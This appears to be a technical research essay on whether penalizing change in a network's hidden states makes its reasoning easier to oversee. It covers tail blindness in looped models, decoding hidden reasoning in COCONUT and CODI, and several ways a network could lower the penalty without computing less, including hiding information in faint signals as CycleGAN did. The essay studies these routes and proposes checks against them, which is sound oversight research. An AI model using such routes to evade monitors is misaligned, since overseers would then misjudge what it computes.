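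The two measures can disagree, because updates small enough to pass the 2 percent test can still add up to a large movement. Huang and colleagues checked for such drift in the keys and values that their model stores for attention. The keys and values changed by 1.23 percent over five loops around loop 25 and by 0.59 percent over five loops around loop 160, so the drift was slow and still shrinking.

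A small angle between successive states can also be misleading. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained networks with different designs and found one whose state never reached a fixed point. Its successive states pointed in almost the same direction only because they kept getting longer, which made each update small compared with the state.

In Huginn, about 0.02 percent of tokens in a set of mathematics problems never settled, and instead circled or kept drifting. A long system prompt that gave the model a persona raised this to 0.14 percent, while padding of the same length raised it only to 0.05 percent. A monitor could flag such tokens easily, but nobody yet knows what this behavior means. Blayney and colleagues warn that the percentages depend on thresholds they chose by looking at plots.

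The main reason these models settle seems to be input injection, which feeds the original input into every loop. In a simplified linear model with input $e$, the state follows

$$x_{r+1} = \rho\,x_r + b\,e .$$

If $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, the state approaches $b\,e/(1-\rho)$, and each loop multiplies its remaining distance from that value by $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.25$, less than 2 percent of the distance is left after three loops. With $\rho = 1$, the same input pushes the state further at every loop. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with $\rho$ fixed at different values. The model with $\rho = 0.25$ behaved consistently when run for far more loops than in training, while with $\rho = 1$ the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

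Training can also encourage states to settle without penalizing change. Huang and colleagues trained one model with five loops and let gradients flow back through all of them. Running it for 64 loops raised its perplexity by more than 25 percent. When they let gradients flow back through only the last two loops, the increase was at most 2 percent. The last loops then have to make good predictions from whatever state they receive, which favours states that further loops leave unchanged. This change in training also made predictions at five loops somewhat worse.

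### What a settled state offers an overseer

Small updates do guarantee some consistency. An attention layer in a looped model uses the same weights at every loop, so if its input barely changes, neither does the pattern of which tokens it reads from. Blayney and colleagues prove a bound that, with the best known constant, becomes

$$\|S_r - S_{r-1}\| \le \frac{B\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\,\|X_r - X_{r-1}\| .$$

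Here $S_r$ is the attention pattern at loop $r$, $X_r$ is the layer's input, $B$ is an upper limit on its size, $\kappa$ is the size of the layer's query and key weights multiplied together, and $d$ is the dimension of the attention head. If $B\kappa/\sqrt{d}$ is 5 and the input changes by 0.01, the pattern changes by at most 0.05. So what a monitor has learned about a layer at loop 10 should still be nearly right at loop 11. In Ouro, which doesn't settle, the layers' behaviour drifted once the model ran for more loops than in training.

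This consistency holds only between loops. A loop usually contains several layers, and each layer can have its own fixed point. The state then follows the same path in every loop and ends where it started. An overseer who looks only at the end of each loop sees no movement, even if the layers in between move the state a long way. OT-Transformer's penalty has the same limitation, because it measures only the movement from one pass through the stack to the next.

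Settling also makes it easier to skip the intermediate loops. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller network to predict the final state directly while the model reads a prompt. This made reading long prompts up to 1.79 times as fast, but lowered average accuracy by 1.0 to 4.5 points. The speedup gives developers a reason to want states that settle, but an overseer who relied on the intermediate loops would have nothing left to inspect while the model reads the prompt. The same problem arises when a rectified flow is compressed into a single step.

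### Tail blindness

A more basic problem is that a settled state may contain no information about how the model reached it. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) calls this tail blindness. Let $G$ be the function that one loop applies, and suppose the state reaches a fixed point $h^*$ at loop $\tau^*$, so that $G(h^*) = h^*$. Every later loop returns the same state, so skipping some of them changes nothing. Any probe or lens gives the same reading at each of these loops, and so does any measure of how the loop responds to small changes in its input. None of these results narrows down what the model could have done before loop $\tau^*$.

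Suppose a model has to determine whether a string of 32 bits contains an odd number of ones. It could go through the bits one at a time, or combine many at once and finish after a few loops. If it then holds the answer "odd" until loop 64, an overseer who decodes the last 20 loops reads "odd" 20 times whichever method the model used.

The argument extends to states that have almost stopped, but small updates alone aren't enough. If an update has length $\varepsilon$ and every further loop shrinks distances by at least a factor $L < 1$, the state can still move by at most

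$$\varepsilon + L\varepsilon + L^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-L}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, at most 0.02 remains when $L = 0.5$. When $L = 0.99$, up to 1 can remain, so the later states could still contain a lot of computation.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in 64 small looped transformers that had learned simple operations on bits. All of them were perfect on inputs of familiar length, and their relative updates were all below 1 percent during the last third of the loops. But on longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The models had evidently learned procedures of very different quality, but the usual measurements didn't reveal the differences. In the 50 models with enough correct answers to test, skipping a single loop never changed a correct answer. The similarity between neighbouring loops was at most weakly related to accuracy on longer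 inputs, with rank correlations between −0.32 and 0.32.

Readings from the early loops were much more informative. For each position in the input, Zhang and colleagues recorded the first loop at which the decoded answer reached its final value and stayed there. If this loop number doesn't grow with the length of the input, the model is using a shortcut. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model is working through the input in order. If it grows with the logarithm of the length, the model is combining pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on.

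In one experiment, models had to combine a sequence of rearrangements of four objects and give the running result at every position. The models that learned the task worked through the sequence in order. When training allowed one loop per position, they got one more position right with each loop, so the correct answer at position 20 appeared at about loop 20. With half as many loops, the models learned to advance two positions per loop.

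To test whether this moving front was part of the computation, the researchers replaced the state at one position and let the remaining loops run. This harmed only later positions, and positions the front had already passed were unaffected. This is good evidence that the early readings reflect the procedure and not just the answer.

How far the front had moved by the end of the normal loop budget also predicted a model's accuracy on longer inputs. The table compares this measure with the similarity of neighbouring loops, using 16 models for each task. It shows each measure's rank correlation with accuracy on inputs two and four times as long as the longest training input.

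| Task | Progress of the front | Similarity of neighbouring loops |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrangements of four objects | 0.83 | −0.02 |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | 0.90 | −0.77 |
| Odd or even number of ones | 0.58 | 0.01 |

Late readings are sometimes useful, as the −0.77 shows. On that task, some models had failed to learn and settled early on a useless state, and their high similarity revealed the failure.

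Replacing late states can mislead too. In the model that solved the task with five objects, the loop repaired almost any damage to answers it had already computed. Only 2 percent of the replaced answers stayed wrong, compared with 95 percent or more in other models. An overseer who altered a state in this model and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the model never used that state.

These models have at most 25 million parameters, and every position in their tasks has a known correct answer. An overseer of a real language model wouldn't know what the running result should be. Still, results from Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, fit the pattern. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes to answer multiple-choice questions from Huginn's states, and the probes' accuracy rose over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off.

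A model with a kinetic-energy penalty might have less tail blindness than these looped models do. Kinetic energy is higher when the pace is uneven, so the penalty favours movement in every loop over a fast start followed by a long rest. Looped models that settle early are smooth only at the end, which makes them an imperfect guide to how well an overseer could monitor a penalized model. Steady movement wouldn't guarantee informative states, however, because every state on a straight path at constant speed is just a mixture of the path's endpoints.

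### Hidden reasoning in COCONUT and CODI

COCONUT and CODI train language models to reason without writing out the steps. The model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, and repeats this a fixed number of times before it answers. COCONUT starts from a model that writes out its reasoning and replaces the written steps with hidden ones, stage by stage. CODI trains written and hidden reasoning side by side and aligns their hidden states at a key token. Neither method includes a change penalty or otherwise requires one hidden step to resemble the next.

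Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using six hidden steps. They first checked whether the models needed those steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when forced to answer immediately. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47 and 98 percent of it before their answers stopped changing. The hidden steps did matter on arithmetic problems, so they tried to read the steps there.

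In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected reasoning is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe passed each hidden state through the output layer and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. In a COCONUT model, 30, 40 and 70 ranked highest at successive points in the hidden reasoning. To check this across many problems, they searched backwards from the answer for a complete chain in which the numbers needed for each step appeared before its result.

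The search found a valid chain behind 93 percent of the correct answers from the COCONUT model based on GPT-2 when numbers could come straight from the question, and behind 65 percent when they could not. The other three models reached 65 to 71 percent with that allowance but 8 to 17 percent without it, because they mostly showed results and not the numbers that went into them. Chains taken from unrelated problems turned up in only 2 to 8 percent of cases, even with five tries each, so the search wasn't just finding patterns in noise. When the models answered wrongly, a correct chain was present 24 to 36 percent of the time.

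An overseer doesn't normally have the correct chain to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to build one from the hidden states alone. For example, if a state shows 30, their method proposes calculations that would give 30, such as 10 × 3. It then changes the 10 in the question to 12 and checks whether the state now shows 36. With three checks per step, the method found a chain behind 93 percent of the GPT-2 COCONUT model's correct answers when only one check had to succeed, and behind 67 percent when all three did. It found chains much less often when the model was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points, so failure to find one could serve as a warning. The test used 460 problems chosen to suit the method, and results for the larger COCONUT model were up to 49 points lower.

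These models learned from written solutions, which may be why their hidden steps resemble written ones. A model that developed hidden reasoning without such examples could be much harder to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also stress that finding a chain doesn't prove that the model used it.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give a strong reason for this caution. They built a control model that had the same staged training as COCONUT but received learned placeholder tokens in place of its own hidden states, so it had no chain of hidden states feeding into one another. On arithmetic, the output layer still decoded correct intermediate results from the control, and overall it did so more often than from CODI. On a graph path-finding task, the control also reproduced a pattern that other researchers had taken as a sign that COCONUT searches several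 routes at once.

They then removed the hidden steps from each trained model, or the placeholders from the control. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Model | Graph task (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 |
| Control with placeholders | 95.4 / 95.6 | 26.4 / 21.4 |
| COCONUT with shuffled training stages | 96.0 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 |

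Arithmetic results were easier to decode from the control than from CODI, but the control lost only 5 points without its placeholders, while CODI lost 16 without its hidden steps. How much an overseer can decode therefore does not reliably show how much the model depends on it. In the last row, the model did better at arithmetic without its hidden steps, so those steps made its answers worse.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed a number in the question, which is a stronger test than decoding alone. It shows that the hidden state tracks the right quantity. Showing that the model then uses that quantity would require a swap inside the hidden state, as in the spider example.

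Aswal and colleagues also report that hidden steps with little influence on the answer were often nearly static, while influential steps changed in a more structured way. In these models, a state that hardly changes may be easy to follow because it has little effect on the answer. A change penalty could produce more nearly static states, and an overseer would need a test like the one in the table to tell whether they matter.

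### Drafts in DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues reported in June 2026 that removing the least likely tokens from DiffusionGemma's hidden vectors didn't harm benchmark results. With the cutoff at 3 percent, at most 33 tokens can remain at each position, few enough for a person to read. This is a stricter test than applying a lens, which only describes a state, because removing tokens changes what the next pass receives. The result therefore shows that the model didn't need the discarded part to answer the benchmark questions.

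The lists show an overseer which wordings the model is considering and when it settles on one, but not why one guess replaces another. The model computes each replacement inside a pass, in layers that are as hard to read as those of any other transformer. If a draft changes from "12" to "15", the overseer can see the correction but not the arithmetic behind it.

The case for reading these drafts is that they are written in words, which is true however much they change. Smaller changes might still help, since an overseer could compare two drafts the way a reviewer compares two versions of a program. But if one early pass makes the decisive change and the next ten don't change the text, only the drafts just before and after that early pass are worth comparing.

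## How a network can lower the penalty without computing less

Training lowers a change penalty in whatever way hurts task performance least. The network can compute less, but it can also shrink all its states, move work to parts the penalty doesn't cover, take more and smaller steps, or carry the same information in weaker signals. An overseer who sees the penalty fall could wrongly conclude that the network has become simpler. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because gradient descent follows any direction that lowers the total loss.

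### Rescaling

The normalization that most language models apply before each block usually divides the state by its root mean square:

$$\text{norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2)+\epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Now multiply the embeddings and the output of every block by a number $c$. Normalization cancels the factor, so each block computes what it did before and adds $c$ times its old update:

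$$c\,x_k + c\,v_k(\text{norm}(c\,x_k)) \;\approx\; c\,\big(x_k + v_k(\text{norm}(x_k))\big) = c\,x_{k+1}.$$

The last normalization removes the factor $c$ before the output layer, so the predictions stay the same while the sum of squared updates is multiplied by $c^2$. With $c = 0.1$, the penalty drops to 1 percent of its original value. The constant $\epsilon$ in the normalization has little effect. If activations have a typical size of 1 and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, then $c = 0.1$ changes the normalized values by 0.05 percent. Even $c = 0.01$ changes them by only about 5 percent, while the penalty falls to a ten-thousandth of its original value.

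This conclusion is derived from the architecture, and it is an open question how far real training would go in this direction. A larger penalty weight would only strengthen the pressure to shrink. A flow must end at a required distribution, which works against such shrinking, but a transformer learns both its embeddings and its output layer, so neither end of its path is fixed.

Under the stability bound for OT-Transformer, a network gains little by shrinking its states. The bound requires a penalty weight $\lambda > TL^2$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which the output layer can stretch a vector. If the output layer includes a normalization, making the states a tenth as long makes $L$ ten times as large, so the required $\lambda$ rises a hundredfold.

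Experiments on weight decay suggest that a training penalty can easily reduce the scale of a network's states. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) continued training a 51-million-parameter model from a point near its peak activation size. Over the stretch of training they compared, the median activation kept growing without weight decay but fell by 11 percent with it, even at a constant learning rate. The peak size of the largest activation varied roughly with the inverse square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak. Weight decay affects activations only through the weights, whereas a change penalty would act on them directly.

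Training may still limit how far the state can shrink. McClendon and colleagues describe the state's size as "close to free in the forward direction" but important in the backward pass, where the gradient through a normalization is proportional to one over that size. States a tenth as large therefore receive gradients ten times as large, which could make training unstable.

### Growth of the state with depth

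In ordinary transformers, the states tend to get longer from layer to layer. Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner measured this in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023). In GPT-2 XL, the length of the state grew by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. Most of the other models they tested also had long stretches of exponential growth, but in some models from the research group EleutherAI the length fell at times. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the size of the states can grow at most exponentially with depth, at a rate that depends on weight decay.

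Geometry accounts for part of the growth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) points out that even an update at right angles to the state lengthens it, and only updates that point backwards shorten it. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that growth is also useful, because writing new information slightly larger to outweigh the old is easier than cancelling the old. A block receives only the normalized state, so it can't easily determine how large a vector it would need to write to cancel old information.

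Later blocks then need larger updates to have the same effect, a problem that *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) calls PreNorm dilution. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate, the squared length of an update that turns the state by a given angle is about 24 times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5. A penalty on squared length would therefore fall mainly on the late layers, and training could reduce the penalty by removing the state's growth.

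For example, if a block moves the state from (1, 0) to (2, 2), the squared update is 5. Moving the state to (1, 1) instead gives the same direction with a squared update of 1, and if all later updates are half as long, the later directions stay the same too. Unlike uniform rescaling, this requires a different correction for each token, so a real network could probably do it only approximately. States grow in ordinary models, so a penalized model could have much unneeded length to remove before it had to change its computation. The growth in ordinary models is not itself evasion, because they have no change penalty to evade.

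One solution is to hold the length of the state constant. Figliolia and Millidge keep the direction of the state on a sphere of fixed radius and store its length as a separate number. They remove the part of each layer's output that points along the state, rescale the rest to a standard length, and multiply it by a learned factor, so that each layer mainly rotates the state. In their comparisons, states in standard models grew up to 120 times as long as in this design. They wanted to give late layers more influence, which is nearly the opposite of what a change penalty does. Still, uniform rescaling would not affect a penalty on the angle of each rotation.

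Oskin faced a similar problem with a penalty on the size of individual activations. If nothing limits the weights that multiply an activation, training can halve the activation and double the weights. Oskin therefore restricted the activations to values between 0 and 1. A network could still keep its activations between 0 and 0.01, but their variance would then be at most 0.000025, below the minimum of 0.003 that Oskin's second penalty enforces. A minimum variance for the states across tokens could serve the same purpose in a network with a change penalty.

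### A component that every state shares

Dividing each update by the length of the state, or penalizing only the angle between states, also blocks uniform rescaling. But these measures have a weakness of their own. Suppose each state is the sum of a fixed vector $s$, the same at every layer, and a remainder $u_k$ of length 1 that carries the computation at right angles to $s$. Then

$$1-\cos(x_k, x_{k+1}) = \frac{1 - u_k\cdot u_{k+1}}{\|s\|^2 + 1}.$$

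If the remainder turns by a right angle, the result is 1 when $s$ is zero and 1/101, or about 0.01, when $s$ has length 10. The remainder turns just as far in both cases, but the measured angle drops from 90 to 8 degrees. The next block receives the remainder at about a tenth of its former size, so its input weights have to be ten times as large and map $s$ to zero. The function stays exactly the same if the remainder has the same length for every token. Otherwise it changes somewhat, because normalization no longer evens out differences in that length.

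This result is also derived, and it extends to a combination of penalties. If $s$ has length 1 and the remainder has length 0.1, both the angular penalty and the squared penalty fall to about 1 percent. The length of the state hardly changes, so fixing that length would not prevent the drop.

The amplification needn't incur much of a penalty either. Normalization layers usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and Heimersheim and Turner note that developers often exempt these gains from weight decay. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that the gains change consistently with depth across 16 language models, so models already use them to treat the state differently at different layers.

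In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that a layer can be essential even if it barely changes the direction of the state. For any labelled dataset without duplicate inputs, one can build a transformer with perfect accuracy in which the layer that turns the state least does so by an arbitrarily small amount, yet removing that layer reduces accuracy to zero. Later layers amplify the small change, while other layers make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

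Hinostroza and colleagues found a milder version of this in ordinary models. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, turns the state very little, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66 percent on average across ten datasets. Over the middle layers of three models, the similarity between a layer's input and output correlated only weakly or moderately with the harm from removing the layer (−0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo). Ranking layers by similarity put a layer at the wrong rank in 94 percent of cases. That figure counts being off by even one rank out of 28 as an error, but more than half of the cases were substantial errors. A penalty on angles would reward a model for making important updates look small, which the training of these models did not do.

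Ordinary models also contain activations that McClendon and colleagues describe as hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at a single token and nearly the same for every input. Leaving the coordinates with these activations out of the angle calculation would require identifying them, which nobody can do in advance. Three training runs of Pythia 410M that differed only in the random seed had no coordinate in common among their top three. In one run the top three settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps, so a penalty applied from the start would act before a designer could identify them.

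Subtracting the average state over all tokens removes any component that every token shares, whichever coordinates it uses. The subtraction doesn't remove a large component that differs between tokens but stays constant from layer to layer. The embedding could supply such a component for each word.

### Relocation and subdivision

If the penalty covers only the residual blocks of an image classifier, a trainable encoder in front of them could learn to separate the classes by itself. The blocks could then leave their input unchanged and incur no penalty, although the whole network computes as much as before. Work can also move between layers. When Shibata and colleagues penalized only the last layer, the jump in the hidden state moved to the layer before it.

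Even a penalty on every block's update misses changes that cancel within the block. Suppose attention adds (3, 0) to the state, and the feed-forward layer uses this large intermediate result and then erases it by adding (−3, 0.1). The block's total update is (0, 0.1), which has a squared length of 0.01, while the squared lengths of the two separate updates add up to 18.01.

Penalizing the two parts separately would expose this, but the feed-forward layer also has hidden activations, often several times as many as the state has coordinates. A penalty on what the layer adds to the state doesn't limit what the layer computes with those activations. A designer who wants the penalty to cover most of the computation should keep the unpenalized parts small or fixed, as Karkar and colleagues did with the pretrained encoder in their MNIST experiment.

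Computation that has moved into an encoder is fairly easy to detect by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output. If the classifier reaches 60 percent accuracy in the ordinary network and 95 percent in the penalized one, much of the computation now happens in the encoder.

A raw sum of squares also falls when the same movement takes more steps, as it did for the point that traveled four units. A network of fixed depth can lower the sum by spreading a change evenly over its layers, and a looped model that sets its own number of loops can lower it by running more of them. Penalizing kinetic energy instead of the raw sum removes the advantage of extra steps.

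The angular penalty in JREG has the same loophole, so 30 turns of 3 degrees receive a much smaller total penalty than one turn of 90 degrees. Penalizing the angle itself would close the loophole, since the small turns still add up to 90 degrees. But it would no longer discourage a single large jump, as JREG is meant to.

For text, the number of edited symbols adds up in the same way, so splitting a rewrite into small patches doesn't lower the total. Splitting does get around a limit on the size of each patch. A model could make a 100-line change in 20 five-line patches without exceeding a five-line limit.

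Splitting one large step into many small ones isn't necessarily bad for oversight, because an overseer may prefer the small steps. But the lower summed penalty isn't evidence that the network now does less.

### Information in small signals

A small change to an input can carry a lot of information. In a grayscale image of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 brightness levels, each pixel can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same. Those three choices per pixel are enough to store about 13 kilobytes, and a viewer would probably not notice the changes.

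Training can produce such a code without anyone asking for it. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of image generators, one that turns aerial photographs into maps and one that turns maps into photographs. Training rewarded each generator for realistic output and the pair for recovering the original image after a round trip. An ordinary map doesn't show details such as the colour of a roof, so the original photograph can't be recovered exactly from it.

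The generators recovered such details anyway. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots looked solid gray on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. Chu and colleagues traced the information to a faint, fine-grained pattern in the map. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 3 of the 256 brightness levels disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect, so the reconstruction depended much more on the fine pattern than on the visible map.

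As training went on, the second generator became more sensitive, so smaller and smaller alterations to a map could make it produce a chosen photograph. In a network with a change penalty, the later layers train together with the earlier ones and could become more sensitive in the same way.

The objective in this study was reconstruction, with no penalty on change. The requirement that the maps look real created the pressure to keep the signal faint. The study therefore shows that joint training can produce a hidden low-amplitude code, but not how often a change penalty would lead to one.

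More recent work shows that language models already keep important information in small components of their states. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions account for 90 percent of the variance in GPT-2's final states, yet removing the variation along them didn't harm its predictions. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which together hold 99 percent of it, raised perplexity from 29 to 269, so the remaining 1 percent contains much of what the model needs.

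Quemy also moved the final state in different directions, each time by 5 percent of its typical length, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

| Direction of the push | Average change in prediction (nats of KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| Eight directions to which the output is most sensitive | 6.0 |
| Eight random directions | 0.56 |
| Eight directions with the most variance | 0.12 |

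A squared penalty is the same for all of these pushes. For small pushes, the effect grows with the square of the distance. If that held over this whole range, a push in a sensitive direction could have the same effect as a push in a random direction with about 9 percent of the penalty. Training could therefore greatly reduce the penalty by shifting the network's updates toward more sensitive directions.

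This mismatch depends on the model. At the final layer of Pythia and Qwen, variance is spread over many directions and roughly matches what the output uses, although in Qwen's middle layers it is concentrated, as in GPT-2. Quemy ran the pushing experiment only on the smallest GPT-2.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, reports something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The components that the lens reads never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the states beyond what random directions did. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest of these components at each token across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but most ordinary next-word predictions stayed intact. The feed-forward layers amplify these directions about ten times as strongly as random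 ones.

A change penalty could thus remove most of the movement in such a model and leave its unspoken reasoning intact. That might even help an overseer, because the lens turns this small component into words. A small update is hard to read only if the overseer has no tool for reading it, so an update's size doesn't determine whether its content is hidden.

Adding fixed-size noise to the states during training would make weak signals unreliable. It would also discourage the network from shrinking all its states uniformly, since the noise would then be larger relative to them. However, the network could respond by repeating the information across many coordinates, and too much noise would harm its performance on the task. Chu and colleagues proposed a different remedy, an extra image channel where the generator could store the missing details openly. The counterpart in a language model might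 be a scratchpad that the overseer can read and the penalty doesn't cover.

Another repair is to measure an update by its effect on the output. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the state, the effect of a small update $v$ is about $Jv$. Shrinking all the states by $c$ turns $v$ into $cv$ and $J$ into $J/c$, so $c$ cancels. A shared component doesn't lower the measure either, because $J$ includes the later amplification. But $J$ differs from token to token, and when Quemy averaged the sensitivity over tokens in the middle layers, the average was no better than variance for choosing which directions to keep. The measure is also high for any update that changes the prediction, including updates the task requires. It is therefore probably more useful for checking a penalized network than for training one.

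### Checks a designer could run

The easiest check is to record the length of the states at every layer alongside the penalty. If the penalty has fallen by 99 percent and the states are a tenth as long, rescaling explains the whole drop.

Noise can separate some of the other explanations. The designer adds random noise to the states of a penalized and an ordinary network that perform equally well, and compares how much their losses rise. How to set the amount of noise matters, as the derivations above imply:

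| How the penalty fell | Noise of a fixed size | Noise in proportion to the state's length | Noise in proportion to the length after subtracting the average state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rescaling | more harm than in the ordinary network | same | same |
| Component shared by all tokens | same | more harm | same |
| Information in small signals | more harm | more harm | more harm |

The predictions assume only one of these has happened. Adding noise also can't reveal relocation or subdivision. Detecting relocation requires the linear classifier described above, and detecting subdivision requires a measure that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

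To test whether small updates matter, Hinostroza and colleagues recommend removing each layer in turn and measuring the loss of accuracy. If the penalized network tolerates the removal of many more layers than the ordinary one, it probably does less computation in those layers. If removing a layer with a tiny update ruins the output, the penalty has made the update small without making it unimportant. The designer should also remove layers in groups, because two layers that do the same job can each look unnecessary while the other is in place.

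Another check is to replace a block with the best affine map from its input to its output, which multiplies the input by a single matrix and adds a constant vector. When Quemy did this to the last block of GPT-2, perplexity rose from 37 to 45, while deleting the block raised it to 170, so an affine map can reproduce most of what that block contributes. If a change penalty reduced computation, replacing blocks with affine maps should do less damage in a penalized network than in an unpenalized one. The only related result suggests the opposite, as Razzhigaev and colleagues found that a cosine penalty made the steps between states less linear.

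The most direct test would be to train smaller networks to imitate the penalized network and the ordinary one. If the penalized network computes less, a network with fewer layers or narrower blocks should be able to reproduce its outputs and intermediate states. The test must include the intermediate states because two networks with the same outputs are equally easy to imitate when only outputs are compared, however differently they work. Rescaling each state to a standard length and subtracting the average before the comparison would keep the smaller network from scoring well by copying a large constant.

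## Which strategies a change penalty excludes and which it favours

Even if a change penalty works as intended and the network computes less, the overseer doesn't know which strategies training has excluded. Ideally these would be the harmful ones, but the penalty depends only on how far the states move.

A hard limit excludes some functions no matter how much they would improve performance on the task, whereas a penalty still allows them if the improvement outweighs the penalty. The hard limits that mathematicians have proved for smooth networks come mostly from continuity.

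### Points that cannot pass each other

Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) prove in *Augmented Neural ODEs* that no flow on a line can send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. The right-hand point starts 2 ahead of the other and would have to finish 2 behind. Its lead changes continuously, so at some moment both points would be in the same place. From then on they would have the same velocity and could never separate. When Dupont et al. trained a flow to make this swap, it sent both points to about 0, the best compromise available.

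A residual network can swap the points −1 and 1 in one step, because the update $v(x) = -2x$ takes $x$ to $-x$ without passing through the positions in between. A cap on the size of each step doesn't prevent the swap, because the network can also make it in small steps. With 21 equal steps of about 0.095, the points are at −0.048 and 0.048 after ten steps, and the eleventh step exchanges them. The kinetic energy of this path is 4 per point, the minimum for traveling two units in unit time.

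Capping the slope of each update does prevent it. The slope is the difference between the updates at two inputs, divided by the distance between those inputs. In the eleventh step above, points 0.095 apart receive updates that differ by 0.19, so the slope has magnitude 2. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks*, prove that if every update has a slope below 1, no number of layers can turn $x$ into $-x$. Each layer changes the gap between two points by less than the gap itself, so the gap never changes sign.

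One test of this used a five-layer network trained to negate random numbers between −10 and 10. With the slope limit, the network's mean squared error was 33.39, about the same as always answering 0. Adding a second dimension to the state reduced the error to below $10^{-10}$.

*Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer, 2026) extends the result to other functions. If a residual network's states have no more dimensions than its input, and its updates are gentle enough relative to the skip connection, its output can't have a peak or a valley at any input, however many layers it has. Such a network can't correctly separate a disc from a ring around it, because the score for "disc" would have to peak somewhere inside the disc. It leaves a tunnel of misclassified points through the ring.

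Kuehn and colleagues' experiment on this task is the closest thing to evidence that keeping updates small changes which functions a network learns. A residual network of width two typically produced no tunnel when trained from standard initial weights, but the tunnel appeared after training when they scaled the initial weights closer to zero. However, the network had no change penalty, and the theorem concerns the slope of the updates, which a penalty on their size limits only indirectly. Networks with almost no skip connection have the same defect, so the most flexible networks are between these two extremes.

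### Extra dimensions

A line is the only space in which continuity always prevents two points from swapping places. In a plane, they can go around each other. Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dissecting Neural ODEs* that their paths can even cross if the velocity field changes over time and the points reach the crossing at different moments.

Dupont and colleagues improved flows by appending zeros to the input, which gives the points extra dimensions to move in. On CIFAR-10, a flow with extra dimensions needed about 50 evaluations of the network to reach a loss of 0.8, compared with about 100 for an ordinary flow.

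Kuehn and Kuntz (2026), in *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs*, prove that a flow in $n+q$ dimensions, with linear layers before and after it, can exactly represent every smooth function with $n$ inputs and $q$ outputs. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels and ten classes, that is 794 dimensions. The least-action classifier of Karkar and colleagues had 6,272 dimensions in its residual blocks, so continuity would probably rule out very little even if those blocks formed an exact flow.

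Language models are even less constrained, because text enters them as a finite set of token vectors. In two or more dimensions, a flow can move any finite set of distinct points to any other positions, as long as those are also distinct.

A hard limit can also fail in a way that is hard to notice. In the plane, no flow can separate the whole disc from the whole ring, but Dupont and colleagues found that a flow trained on a finite set of points squeezed the inner points out through gaps between the outer ones. Its training loss was close to zero, yet it generalized poorly. An overseer who looked only at training results would think the network had learned the function the limit forbids. To see the limit's effect, the overseer would have to test points between the training examples.

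### The price of a swap

Once the points can move in a plane, they can swap places with finite kinetic energy. If each point follows half of a circle of radius 1 in one unit of time, it travels a distance of $\pi$, and its kinetic energy is $\pi^2 \approx 9.87$. The points stay on opposite sides of the circle, so they never meet.

They can also take a much shorter route. Let one point go from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) in two straight segments through $(0, h)$, while the other returns through $(0, -h)$. Each path has length $2\sqrt{1+h^2}$, so the kinetic energy per point is

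$$4(1+h^2).$$

With $h = 0.1$, the penalty is 4.04. It approaches 4 as $h$ shrinks but never reaches it, because the points would collide at $h=0$. A kinetic penalty alone therefore does not exclude the swap, since it penalizes the swap hardly more than moving two points the same distance with nothing in the way.

The short route needs a velocity field that changes sharply. Halfway through, the points are $2h$ apart and their horizontal velocities are −2 and 2. With $h = 0.1$, the velocity has to change by 4 within a distance of 0.2. The Jacobian term that Finlay and colleagues added to their kinetic penalty is large for such fields.

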